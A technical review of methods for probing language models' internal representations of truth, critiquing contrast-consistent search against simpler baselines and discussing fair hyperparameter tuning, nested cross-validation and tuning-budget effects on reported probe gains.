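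The loss does not determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways on the test set and reported the higher accuracy. With 400 test questions, reporting the higher score would raise the average accuracy of random guesses from 50% to about 52%.

Logic can also determine which group contains the false statements. If two statements land in opposite groups, one of them is false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement. The group this joined statement lands in must be the false one. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky et al., 2023) used conjunctions in this way to make CCS fully unsupervised.

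### The original comparison

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. The main baseline was the model's zero-shot answer, meaning the answer it prefers when prompted without worked examples. They strengthened this baseline by moving the threshold until each model gave both answers equally often. The ceiling was logistic regression with labels on the same contrast pairs. These are the average accuracies in percent:

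| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Gain | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | −2.2 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | +2.2 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | +5.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | +12.7 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | +1.7 | 89.8 |
| Average | 67.2 | 71.2 | +4.0 | 83.7 |

The average excludes the sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. T0's zero-shot answers scored 90.5%, compared with 77.6% for CCS.

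More than half of the total gain comes from T5. Without it, the average gain is about 1.9 points. T5 and GPT-J, the two models that did worst when prompted, gained the most. UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained to answer questions, gained only 1.7 points. A large part of the reported gain therefore reflects how poorly plain T5 performs when prompted.

Accuracy also varied widely between datasets. With DeBERTa, CCS reached about 94% on Amazon product reviews, far above its average of 78.5%. When Burns and colleagues made DeBERTa's outputs uninformative, CCS still scored 93.7% on those reviews, while the zero-shot baseline scored 71.6%. This shows that activations can contain information missing from a particular output, but the test is little evidence of how CCS compares with a good prompt, because the baseline was deliberately weakened.

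CCS was also less sensitive to prompt wording. The standard deviation of its accuracy across prompts was 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for zero-shot answers. However, each CCS probe was trained on all the prompts for a dataset, about nine on average, while each zero-shot answer used only one. Averaging the model's answers over the same prompts would have been a fairer baseline.

Another experiment tried to make the models answer wrongly. Burns and colleagues put absurd answers before each question, for example that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This looks like evidence that CCS can find knowledge that a model doesn't express, but there are several reasons for caution:

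- No other model's zero-shot accuracy fell by more than three points.
- Correct answers in the prefix had a similar effect, so the model may have been confused by the unusual text rather than imitating false statements.
- A clustering method that doesn't use the CCS loss also rose, from 80.0% to 83.4%.
- CCS itself fell from 81.0% to 73.5% when it read UnifiedQA's decoder, the part that produces the output, instead of its encoder, which processes the input.

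The resistance to misleading text therefore seems to depend on where in the model a probe reads. A suitable baseline is early exit, which takes the model's answer from an intermediate layer. Bashkansky and colleagues later added this baseline to the original experiments.

### Simpler methods on the same pairs

In the original paper, Burns and colleagues also tested the CCS loss against two other methods. The first takes the difference between the two normalised activation vectors in each pair and applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which these differences vary most. The sign of each difference along that direction gives the answer. This method averaged 70.1%, only 1.1 points below CCS, and beat CCS by 3.6 points on RoBERTa. The second, a clustering method, looks for a direction that splits the differences into two groups. It averaged 70.2%.

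Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, credit Scott Emmons with pointing out that PCA is nearly as effective as CCS, which suggests that the contrast pairs do much of the work. A short calculation, which Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) give in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explains why the two methods behave alike. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the positions of the "Yes" and "No" versions along some direction. Normalisation makes both averages zero, so

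$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y) = E[X^2] + E[Y^2] - 2E[XY].$$

The first two terms are large when the versions lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term increases the sum when they lie on opposite sides of zero, which corresponds to consistency. PCA maximises this sum, so it already favours the properties that the CCS loss was designed to find.

Farquhar and colleagues also compared the predictions of CCS and PCA question by question, and found that the two methods agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. This result fits the calculation, although some of the agreement would arise anyway because some questions are harder than others for any method.

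Even the remaining 1.1 points may not come from the loss. CCS learns its threshold, while the PCA version always uses zero. Comparing AUROCs would have removed this difference. Fry and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, replaced the CCS loss with another and got a probe with very similar weights. In tentative results, the new loss gave higher accuracy than CCS when used with a better setting.

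### Random probes and multiple directions

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, reran CCS on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a labelled probe was at least 90% accurate. Probes with random weights, oriented the same way as CCS, averaged 75% on some of the easy datasets. Choosing the better orientation adds only about two points to guesses unrelated to truth, so it can't explain this result. The difference between true and false must already be so prominent in the normalised activations that many arbitrary directions capture it.

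One of the CCS authors replied that going from 75% to 95% accuracy still removes four fifths of the errors. The author also expected random probes to do worse on harder datasets and other models, but agreed that future work should include them.

Roger then fitted CCS repeatedly, each time requiring the new direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, excluding the first direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%. Roger concluded that there are many truth-like directions and that it might be hard to work out which one represents the model's beliefs.

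The CCS author disagreed, because many directions can separate two distant groups of points while giving the same answers. For example, if every true statement lies at (1, 1, 1) and every false one at (−1, −1, −1), each of the three perpendicular axes classifies every statement correctly. Roger's data fit this explanation fairly well. Removing the difference-of-means direction reduced both CCS and labelled probes to chance, which would be surprising if the 20 directions carried separate information. Checking whether the 20 probes give different answers on new statements would test the two explanations more directly.

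On test data, the trained probes sometimes had a higher loss than a probe that outputs 0.4 for everything, which has a loss of 0.2. This also casts doubt on the reasoning behind CCS. A probe with such a high loss can still be accurate. For example, the two questions in the table above have an average loss of 0.25, and both answers are correct. CCS can therefore find a direction that is useful but doesn't obey the rules of logic on new questions. The CCS author considered accuracy more important than loss, and added that new questions can always go into the training data because the method needs no labels.

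Small changes in format also affected accuracy. When Roger added "That's right!" after the answer, CCS on GPT-J's last layer became much less accurate, while logistic regression was unaffected. CCS was more robust to this change eight layers earlier. Testing only the last layer could therefore underestimate CCS as easily as overestimate it.

### Why irrelevant features can fool CCS

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the loss cannot distinguish truth from other features. For any yes-no property $h$ of the questions, such as whether a question contains the letter "k", consider a probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$. Its consistency term is zero because the probabilities add up to one, and its confidence term is zero because one probability is always zero. The probe therefore has zero loss, but it outputs $h$ instead of the answer.

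Their second theorem covers imperfect probes. It shows that replacing both of a probe's probabilities with one minus their values, on any chosen questions, changes the answers but not the loss. This holds for a slightly corrected version of the loss that treats high and low probabilities alike. Neither theorem shows that training will find such a probe or that a linear probe can express it, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

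Farquhar et al. (2023) added "Banana" to a random half of a set of film-review prompts and "Shed" to the other half, then fitted each method from 50 random starting points. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, every unsupervised method fell to 50% accuracy at telling positive from negative reviews. PCA detected the added word instead. CCS results varied with the starting point, but many probes identified the word with 100% accuracy.

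This is puzzling at first, because CCS needs something that changes between the two versions of a pair, and the added word is the same in both. Laurito and colleagues explain that a model may also represent combinations of features. In the toy example below, a model has one entry for the added word, one for the word combined with the label ("positive" or "negative") and one for truth. Truth is also a combination, since "the sentiment is positive" is true only if the review matches the label. Each cell gives the normalised value for the "positive" version, then the "negative" one.

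| Review and added word | Word | Word × label | Truth (review × label) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, "Banana" | 1, 1 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Positive, "Shed" | −1, −1 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Negative, "Banana" | 1, 1 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Negative, "Shed" | −1, −1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |

The entry for the word alone doesn't change within a pair, so it fails the consistency test. The combined entry changes sign in every pair, as truth does. The CCS loss doesn't favor truth over the combined entry, and CCS will tend to find whichever of the two varies more. Keeping the best of ten runs doesn't help, because a probe for either one has a low loss.

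Farquhar and colleagues also tried more realistic distractions. When the prompt gave the opinion of an expert called Alice, the methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment, although with an instruction-tuned version of T5 this effect was clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times. In another test, examples showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer for companies, while the other unsupervised methods usually gave the right one.

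These probes do not necessarily represent Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a probe could instead detect whether the label repeats the word Alice used, which is the same kind of combination as "word × label" in the table.

Burns has argued that a model probably has only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and find the one that represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many such features, because predicting internet text requires tracking what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. von Klinski and colleagues have since tested a related concern on eight probes from earlier work, using 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed to flag the falsehoods reliably, especially in comparisons of right and wrong answers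 given under the same character prompt.

### Repairs

Laurito and colleagues developed cluster normalisation to remove distractions before fitting the probe. The method averages the two activation vectors in each pair, groups pairs with similar averages and normalises each group separately. In the toy example, averaging cancels the two combined entries but keeps the word, so the groups are the "Banana" reviews and the "Shed" reviews. Within the "Banana" group, "word × label" is always 1 in the "positive" version, so subtracting the group average removes it. Truth varies within the group, so it remains.

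By the same calculation, averaging would also keep any entry the model has for the sentiment of the review itself. If the groups were based on sentiment, the normalisation would remove information about truth. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the averages contain nothing related to truth, which seemed to hold in their tests.

These are their average accuracies for Mistral-7B. The last two rows come from a dataset of true and false claims, the first with a plain question and the second with instructions addressed to a careful "Professor Smith".

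| Test | CCS | CCS, clustered | PCA | PCA, clustered | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Plain question | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Professor Smith | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Clustering helps considerably against random words, but logistic regression still performs far better, so the activations contain information that the repaired methods miss. Clustering makes no difference to the effect of prompt wording.

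The study also suggests that Farquhar and colleagues' results depend on the model. On Mistral-7B, only a few CCS probes tracked Alice's opinion, although most still scored near chance on the reviews. On other models, the opinion often interfered with CCS, but less than in the original experiments. In the test with wrong answers about companies, standard CCS stayed accurate on all three models that Laurito and colleagues tried.

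Schouten and Bloem (2025) instead changed how CCS is fitted. They rewrote it as an eigenproblem, a standard matrix calculation with an exact solution, so it needs no random restarts. This version is more convenient but performs similarly to the original, so it doesn't close the gap to probes trained on labelled data.

### Negated sentences and quirky models

Burns and colleagues mostly built pairs by adding different answers to the same prompt. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) instead used ordinary sentences and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". CCS consistently reached a low loss on LLaMA 30B, but its accuracy was only 50% to 57%, according to *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, their summary of the paper.

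Overfitting probably contributed to this. One of their datasets had 550 negated sentences, while each activation vector had several thousand entries. With so few examples, a linear probe can produce almost any pattern of answers with very low loss, so Farquhar and colleagues' first theorem applies in practice too.

Supervised probes also failed. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on labelled data, following Azaria and Mitchell, and tested them on negated sentences, where five of six scored worse than chance. Accuracy remained poor after they added negated sentences from another topic to the training data. All these probes read layers near the end of the model, and results from Poulis and colleagues suggest that middle layers might have worked better.

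The quirky models of Mallen and colleagues, which answer correctly for "Alice" and wrongly for "Bob", are closer to the intended use of CCS. The table shows the share of the performance gap that each probe recovered on Bob's hard questions. Unless noted otherwise, the probes were trained only on Alice's easy questions.

| Probe | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 75% |
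| Difference of means on contrast pairs | 72% |
| Logistic regression without contrast pairs | 68% |
| CCS | 54% |
| PCA on contrast pairs | 54% |
| PCA, trained on all questions | 36% |
| CCS, trained on all questions | 15% |

CCS and PCA tie, so the CCS loss again gives no improvement over PCA. The original motivation for a method without labels was that it could learn from questions nobody can answer, but in the last two rows, including Bob's prompts and the hard questions made both methods much worse. Logistic regression's lead might have been larger if Mallen and colleagues had tuned its penalty.

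Varied prompt wording caused similar problems. When Mallen and colleagues mixed at least ten prompt templates on Mistral 7B, the share that CCS recovered fell from 67% to −1%, while the share for logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. Ending every prompt with the same question raised the CCS share to 52%.

CCS did have one advantage, which was that it rarely switched to predicting Bob's wrong answers, so its score on Alice's questions predicted its score on Bob's well. Labelled probes sometimes did well on Alice's questions but predicted Bob's wrong answers on his, particularly in later layers, so they required a more careful choice of layer.

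### Where the original gain came from

The averages of Burns and colleagues can be arranged to show what each step adds:

| Method | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot answers | 62.8% | |
| Zero-shot answers, balanced between the two labels | 67.2% | +4.4 |
| PCA on contrast pairs | 70.1% | +2.9 |
| CCS | 71.2% | +1.1 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 83.7% | +12.5 |

The gain over the uncalibrated zero-shot answers would have been 8.4 points, with more than half of it due to the baseline's poorly placed threshold. Burns and colleagues avoided this error by calibrating the baseline, which left a gain of four points. PCA accounts for 2.9 of those points, and the CCS loss and its learned threshold together account for at most 1.1.

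The 2.9 points include the effects of both reading activations and using contrast pairs. Running PCA on single statements would help separate the two. The closest available evidence comes from Mallen and colleagues, who found that the share recovered by logistic regression rose from 68% to 75% with contrast pairs. That comparison also changed which token the probe read, so the pairs may not account for the whole increase.

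Burns and colleagues also balanced every dataset so that both answers were correct equally often. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that CCS and related methods can fail without this balance, so the balancing acts as hidden supervision.

In the toy example, when both answers are equally common, the difference in the truth entry within a pair is 2 or −2, which gives a variance of 4. If "yes" is correct 90% of the time, normalisation shifts these differences to 0.4 and −3.6, and the variance falls to 1.44. An irrelevant feature that still splits the data evenly keeps its full variance, which can now exceed that of the truth entry. Balancing the data requires knowing the answers, so it can't be done for questions nobody can answer.

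The first CCS paper already included PCA, the baseline that showed how little the CCS loss contributed. Burns and colleagues presented the PCA result as evidence that truth is easy to find in activations and left it out of their main results table. They also didn't test random probes, which would have shown that baseline accuracy on some easy datasets was about 75% instead of 50%, or add an irrelevant word to the prompts, which would have shown that CCS could learn something other than truth.

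## Giving every method the same tuning budget

A paper can include all the right baselines and still report an inflated gain if its author tuned the new probe for weeks and ran the baselines once with default settings. A method's tuning budget is the number of settings tried for it, plus the data, computation and human effort used to choose among them. When budgets are unequal, the method with less tuning falls further short of its best score, and the other has more chances to score well by luck.

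### What there is to tune

| Method | Settings somebody has to choose |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Penalty, layer, token or pooling, scaling |
| Difference of means | Layer, token or pooling, covariance correction |
| Small neural network | The same as logistic regression, plus width, depth, learning rate, dropout and when to stop |
| Attention probe, which learns how much weight each token gets | Layer, number of attention heads, learning rate, weight decay, number of training passes |
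| Text-only classifier | Single words or phrases, weighting of common words, penalty |
| Prompted baseline | Wording, worked examples, the answer tokens to compare, the model |

Authors don't always search the same settings for every method. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chose its layers by the cross-validated score of a difference-of-means probe, and those layers may suit that probe better than the others. It used one fixed learning rate for its attention probe and one fixed penalty for its logistic probes. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, the probes used the layer with the highest reported AUROC, while a competing method called INSIDE always used the final layer. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) tuned its probe more carefully, choosing the layer, one of three kinds of pooling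 and one of six penalties on validation data.

Prompt wording is also a setting to tune, and Hopkins and colleagues showed in their tests that it can change the score considerably. An author who tries 50 versions of a probe should therefore also try a range of prompts and choose one using the same validation examples.

Tuning can miss errors that aren't among the settings being tuned. Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally used different numerical precision for training and testing, and their probe's AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16. Someone who makes this mistake with a baseline may never notice, because they expected a low score.

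### How unequal search creates gains from noise

Suppose a researcher tries a new probe at 40 layers, with five penalties and five token positions, for a total of 1,000 settings. Suppose also that all the settings are equally good, and that their measured AUROCs differ only by independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A validation set of 500 true and 500 false statements produces about this much noise for a probe with an AUROC of 0.90.

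The highest of 1,000 such measurements lies 3.24 standard deviations above the mean on average, or about 0.032. If the researcher reports that score, the probe appears to beat an equally good baseline by an amount that depends on how many settings the baseline had:

| Settings tried for the baseline | Average gain from noise alone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 0 |

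Real settings are not independent. Probes at layers 20 and 21 read similar activations, and all the probes face the same validation statements, so a sample that happens to be easy raises all their scores together. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, each error consists of a part that all settings share and a part of its own. The shared part doesn't help any setting overtake the others, and it averages out to zero. The expected excess of the best of $n$ settings is therefore

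$$\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m_n ,$$

where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. For 1,000 settings, the excess falls from 0.032 to 0.010 with a correlation of 0.9 and to 0.003 with 0.99.

Correlations between neighbouring layers are probably high. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found that layers 17 to 21 of Qwen2.5-7B each scored above 0.93 on TruthfulQA. Averaging the predictions from several good layers raised AUROC by less than 0.01 in all nine combinations of model and dataset. If the layers' errors were independent, averaging would have helped more. The excess is also smaller when many settings are truly bad, since those are unlikely to score highest by luck.

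### Comparing methods at every budget

More trials also find settings that really are better, so the ranking of two methods can depend on the budget even without any luck. Dodge, Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the expected best validation score for every number of trials up to the number actually run. This needs no new experiments if the author chose the settings at random. With the scores of $B$ trials in ascending order, $v_1 \le \dots \le v_B$, their estimate for $n$ trials is

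$$\sum_{j=1}^{B}\left[\left(\frac{j}{B}\right)^n-\left(\frac{j-1}{B}\right)^n\right]v_j .$$

The bracket is the probability that $v_j$ is the highest of $n$ random draws from the list. Because these draws can pick the same trial twice, the estimate is too low on average, as Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved. Their corrected version counts only sets of $n$ different trials:

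$$\sum_{j=n}^{B}\frac{\binom{j-1}{n-1}}{\binom{B}{n}}\,v_j .$$

For example, suppose a text-only classifier scores 0.80, 0.84, 0.86, 0.88 and 0.90 in five random trials. The corrected formula gives these values:

| Trials | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best score | 0.856 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.896 | 0.900 |

The original formula gives 0.875 for two trials and 0.892 for five. A new probe scoring 0.89 would be 0.034 ahead of this baseline after one trial and 0.01 behind it after five. The curve is still rising after five trials, so five were probably too few.

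In an experiment by Dodge and colleagues, logistic regression on word counts classified film reviews better than a neural network when each had fewer than ten tuning trials, but the neural network did better with more. They also re-tuned four models from an earlier paper on logical inference between sentences. Matching the published scores took from two trials for the simplest baseline to 20 for the earlier paper's own model. Larger budgets improved all four models considerably.

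These curves are uncertain when they are based on few trials. In simulations by Tang and colleagues with 50 trials, 95% confidence intervals from resampling contained the true value only about 70% of the time by $n=20$. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) gives confidence bands with exact coverage, but they can be very wide. In a comparison with 48 trials in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025), bands that make no assumption about the distribution of scores became uninformative after eight trials.

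Some unequal comparisons are informative even without a curve. Dodge and colleagues point out that if a method with a small budget beats one with a large budget, giving the first method more trials would not change the conclusion. If the method with the large budget wins, either the method or the budget could be the cause. Most probe papers report this second kind of comparison, because the author has worked longest on the new probe.

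### Nested cross-validation

A separate test set removes the luck that comes from selection, provided nobody uses it to choose anything. Truth datasets are often too small to spare many statements for this purpose. Nested cross-validation makes better use of them:

1. Divide the data into five outer folds, keeping all answers to one question in the same fold.
2. Set one fold aside. Run the entire search on the other four, using cross-validation within them to compare all 1,000 settings.
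3. Refit the probe with the winning setting on all four folds and score it on the fold set aside.
4. Repeat this for each of the other outer folds and average the five scores.

Every score now comes from statements that had no influence on the choice of settings, so a setting that won by luck loses its advantage. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) quotes Varma and Simon's finding that the resulting estimate is "almost unbiased". The selected layers or penalties can differ between outer folds without invalidating the average, because it describes the whole search procedure and not one probe. To get a probe for use, a researcher runs the search once more on all the data.

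The usual alternative to nested cross-validation is flat cross-validation, which chooses the setting with the best cross-validated score and reports that same score. With 1,000 settings, flat cross-validation takes 5,000 fits and nested takes about 25,000. The nested version is still practical for linear probes. Lee and colleagues scored every layer of a model by five-fold cross-validation on 5,000 examples in about 30 seconds, or roughly 0.2 seconds per fit. At that speed, 25,000 fits take less than an hour and a half.

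Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, questioned whether nested cross-validation is worth the extra work. Across 12 algorithms and 115 datasets, flat cross-validation usually picked an algorithm about as good as the one nested cross-validation picked. This held for algorithms with few settings to tune. Their scores are inflated by similar amounts, so the inflation cancels out when they are compared. It doesn't cancel out when a probe has 1,000 settings and its baseline has five. Flat cross-validation also gives scores that are too high, which matters when reporting the size of a gain.

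Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, applied the nested method to a truth probe, choosing the layer and number of dimensions in the inner loop. They reported a bias of +0.005 for Qwen2-7B and −0.026 for GPT-2-Large and called it negligible, though the second figure is larger in magnitude than many published gains. Luck in selection should push both figures in the same direction, so their opposite signs suggest that they mostly reflect how the data happened to be split.

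According to *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), nested cross-validation cannot correct wrong labels or outer folds that separate related examples. It also cannot make up for too little tuning of the baseline. If the search includes only one penalty, the outer folds give a valid estimate of a badly tuned probe's performance.

### A gain that shrank from 0.071 to 0.003

Lee and colleagues give an unusually clear measurement of how much tuning improves a baseline. Their method, LayerMix, scores every layer by cross-validation, fits a logistic regression at each of the five best layers and averages the predicted probabilities. They tested it on supplied answers from three datasets, including TruthfulQA, and compared it with logistic regression on a single layer.

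The crucial setting is $C$, which is how the software library scikit-learn expresses the penalty. A smaller $C$ means a stronger penalty. In the notation of the logistic loss given earlier, $\lambda = 1/(nC)$ for $n$ training examples. With 4,000 examples, the library's default of $C=1.0$ corresponds to $\lambda=0.00025$ and $C=0.001$ to $\lambda=0.25$. LayerMix used $C=0.001$. The table shows how the baseline's settings change the apparent gain on three instruction-tuned models, where LayerMix scored 0.960:

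| Baseline | AUROC | Apparent gain of LayerMix |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer, $C=1.0$ | 0.889 | 0.071 |
| Last layer, $C=0.001$ | 0.921 | 0.039 |
| Best layer, $C=1.0$ | 0.935 | 0.025 |
| Best layer, $C=0.001$ | 0.957 | 0.003 |

Choosing a better layer and a stronger penalty removes 96% of the largest gain. The penalty can also change which baseline is best. At the best layer, a small neural network on 64 compressed features scored 0.938, slightly ahead of logistic regression with $C=1.0$. The network reached 0.950 without the compression, but logistic regression with a stronger penalty ($C=0.001$) scored higher.

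The remaining 0.003 is too small to settle whether averaging layers helps, because Lee and colleagues' estimates shifted by up to 0.010 when they repeated their analysis with a stricter nested cross-validation. They also picked the baseline's best layer by the score they report, which gives the baseline a small unfair advantage. They acknowledge that LayerMix's main benefit is that nobody has to find the best layer in advance.

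In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) insert a few learned vectors into the model's input and fit a linear probe to the resulting activations. They tuned the layer, the number of inserted vectors and their position. For the ordinary linear probe, they tuned only the layer and left $C$ at 1.0, as Hussain and Kantarcioglu did for their probes. The gains from PEP ranged from 0.005 to 0.113 across nine combinations of model and dataset.

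In Lee and colleagues' tests, the penalty alone made a difference of 0.022 to 0.032. If it had the same effect here, it would explain one or two of the nine gains, but the effect may have been larger. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.766 to 0.755 between the smallest and the largest model, while PEP's rose from 0.793 to 0.868. The activation vectors grow from 1,024 to 5,120 entries between these models, so a weak penalty should hurt the baseline most on the largest one. The inserted vectors could also be more useful to a larger model. Trying a few penalties would show how much each explanation contributes.

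A simple method can also benefit from an untuned baseline. Cho and colleagues compared logistic regression at a fixed $C=0.1$ with a rule that measures an activation's distance, within a small subspace, from the average activations for correct and incorrect answers. With 400 labelled examples from Qwen2-7B, the rule scored 0.907 and logistic regression scored 0.894. Strongly penalised logistic regression behaves much like a comparison of averages, so tuning the penalty might close this gap.

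### Methods outside their intended setting

Lee and colleagues also tested 12 more complex designs, and none beat logistic regression. Eleven scored between 0.680 and 0.890 when trained and tested on the same dataset, compared with 0.952 for logistic regression on the three base models. The twelfth aligns one dataset with another, so this test doesn't apply to it.

These designs got much smaller tuning budgets than logistic regression. Lee and colleagues ran each at one fixed setting, usually $C=0.001$, which a search had found best for the full activation vectors. Some of the designs reduce an example to between 12 and 124 numbers, and the best penalty for those may be quite different. One design joins the activations of three layers and scored 0.870, although the middle layer alone scored 0.941. A regression on all three could give the other two layers no weight, so the 0.07 drop is evidence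 of a problem with the fit.

Other comparisons in the paper have the same weakness. At the best layer, a version of SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's neural network, scored 0.919, while logistic regression and another small neural network tested by Lee and colleagues both averaged 0.952. The way they trained SAPLMA is therefore a more likely reason for its low score than the one they give, which is that the signal is linear and so a more flexible probe gains nothing. They also report that on TruthfulQA, compressing the activations to the five directions of greatest variance scores 0.795, much worse than the 0.926 from choosing five directions with the help of the labels. But the first method reaches 0.925 with 100 directions.

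Several published methods score close to chance in the main comparison. CCS gets 0.537, ICR Probe 0.578 and HaloScope 0.606. Lee and colleagues say that some of these methods, including HaloScope and ICR Probe, were designed for answers that a model generates itself, and that the low scores don't cast doubt on the published results. Their own simplified version of ICR Probe reached 0.798, so the original's low score is weak evidence of what its idea can achieve.

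CCS needs contrast pairs, and the paper doesn't explain how its pairs were built. LLM-Check scores exactly 0.500 on all three datasets. Random scoring would usually land slightly above or below 0.500, so the program probably gave every answer the same score. Beating a baseline that fails in this way isn't evidence that a new probe is an improvement. Reproducing a published score first would catch such failures.

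The proposed approach has the same difficulty outside its own setting. Lee and colleagues applied the difference-of-means direction from supplied answers to 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had generated to TruthfulQA questions, and the AUROC was 0.477. With 447 correct and 370 incorrect answers, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 0.02, so this is no better than guessing. They did not test the tuned regression or report a score for a probe trained on the generated answers, so we can't tell whether the signal is absent there or lies in another direction. Either way, the ranking of methods on supplied answers may not hold on generated ones.

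*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) trained probes to judge each token of freely written text, and a neural network beat a linear probe by 5.6% in accuracy on one dataset of long answers. This result disagrees with those of Lee and colleagues, who attribute the disagreement to the difference between the two tasks.

### Sparse-autoencoder probes against tuned baselines

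A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. People can often tell what a feature responds to, and researchers hoped that probes built on these features would need less data or transfer better. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 classification datasets, including one about whether answers to science questions are correct.

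The researchers used five kinds of baseline, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks, and tried ten settings of each. For every dataset, they selected the method with the best validation score and measured its AUROC on the test set. They then added sparse-autoencoder probes to the options and repeated the process. The difference in test AUROC shows how much the probes add for someone who already has the baselines, and a lucky validation score can't inflate it.

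With plenty of balanced data, a sparse-autoencoder probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, but choosing those probes slightly lowered the average test score. At least some of the validation wins must therefore have been luck. Adding sparse-autoencoder probes also brought no average improvement when training data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, they did no better when some labels were wrong, and they often did worse on altered test data.

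An earlier study had found a small advantage for sparse-autoencoder probes. It took the highest value of each feature across all tokens, and it treated the ordinary activations the same way for its baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this works poorly for ordinary activations. They gave the baseline an attention probe instead, which computes

$$\sum_t a_t\, v^\top h_t, \qquad a_t=\frac{e^{q^\top h_t}}{\sum_s e^{q^\top h_s}},$$

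where $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$, and $q$ and $v$ are learned vectors. On 60 datasets, sparse-autoencoder probes that read all tokens beat baselines that read only the last one in 19.6% of cases. Once the baselines could also read all tokens, the share fell to 8.7%. More than half of the wins had come from giving the two sides different inputs.

The comparison slightly favours the baselines because Kantamneni and colleagues used the layer where the baselines did best. They acknowledge that further work on sparse-autoencoder probes could change the result, and they ask for equal effort on the baselines.

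### Ways to equalise the budgets

Giving every method the same number of trials is simple and easy to check, but it treats methods unequally if one has a single important setting and another has eight. Ten trials can cover the useful range of a regularization penalty but only a tiny part of the possible settings for a neural network. An equal budget also ignores earlier tuning work. Dodge and colleagues note that familiar methods often start with better search ranges because others have spent years narrowing them.

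Giving methods equal computation can lead to a very different comparison from giving them equal numbers of trials. In the film-review experiment, one trial took about 1.6 seconds for logistic regression and 39 seconds for the neural network, on different hardware, so ten trials of the network would take as long as about 250 of the regression. The difference is even greater for probes. One training run of PEP on TriviaQA with an 8-billion-parameter model took about 85 minutes, long enough for more than 10,000 logistic fits at the speed Lee and colleagues reported. Equal computation is the right standard if the question is which method gives the best result for a given amount of it.

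Most papers claim that the new probe is better when both methods are at their best. Testing that claim means tuning each method until its validation score stops improving. A practical rule is to double the number of trials until the best score rises by less than a margin fixed in advance, and to widen a hyperparameter's search range whenever its best value lies at the edge. Running many trials can inflate the best validation score, so the final score has to come from an untouched test set or from nested cross-validation.

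Research on recommender systems offers some guidance on how many tuning trials are enough. Schnabel (2022), in *Where Do We Go From Here?*, compared three search methods with 50 trials each, using 12 recommenders and ten datasets. Bayesian search was the fastest, random search ended up almost as good, and a regular grid did worst. Most recommenders achieved 90% to 95% of their total improvement within 40 trials, so Schnabel advises running at least that many. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair and Rigorous Evaluations*, tried seven search methods on six recommenders and concluded that the most suitable one depends on the model and the data. Using the same search method for every model can therefore favour some models over others.

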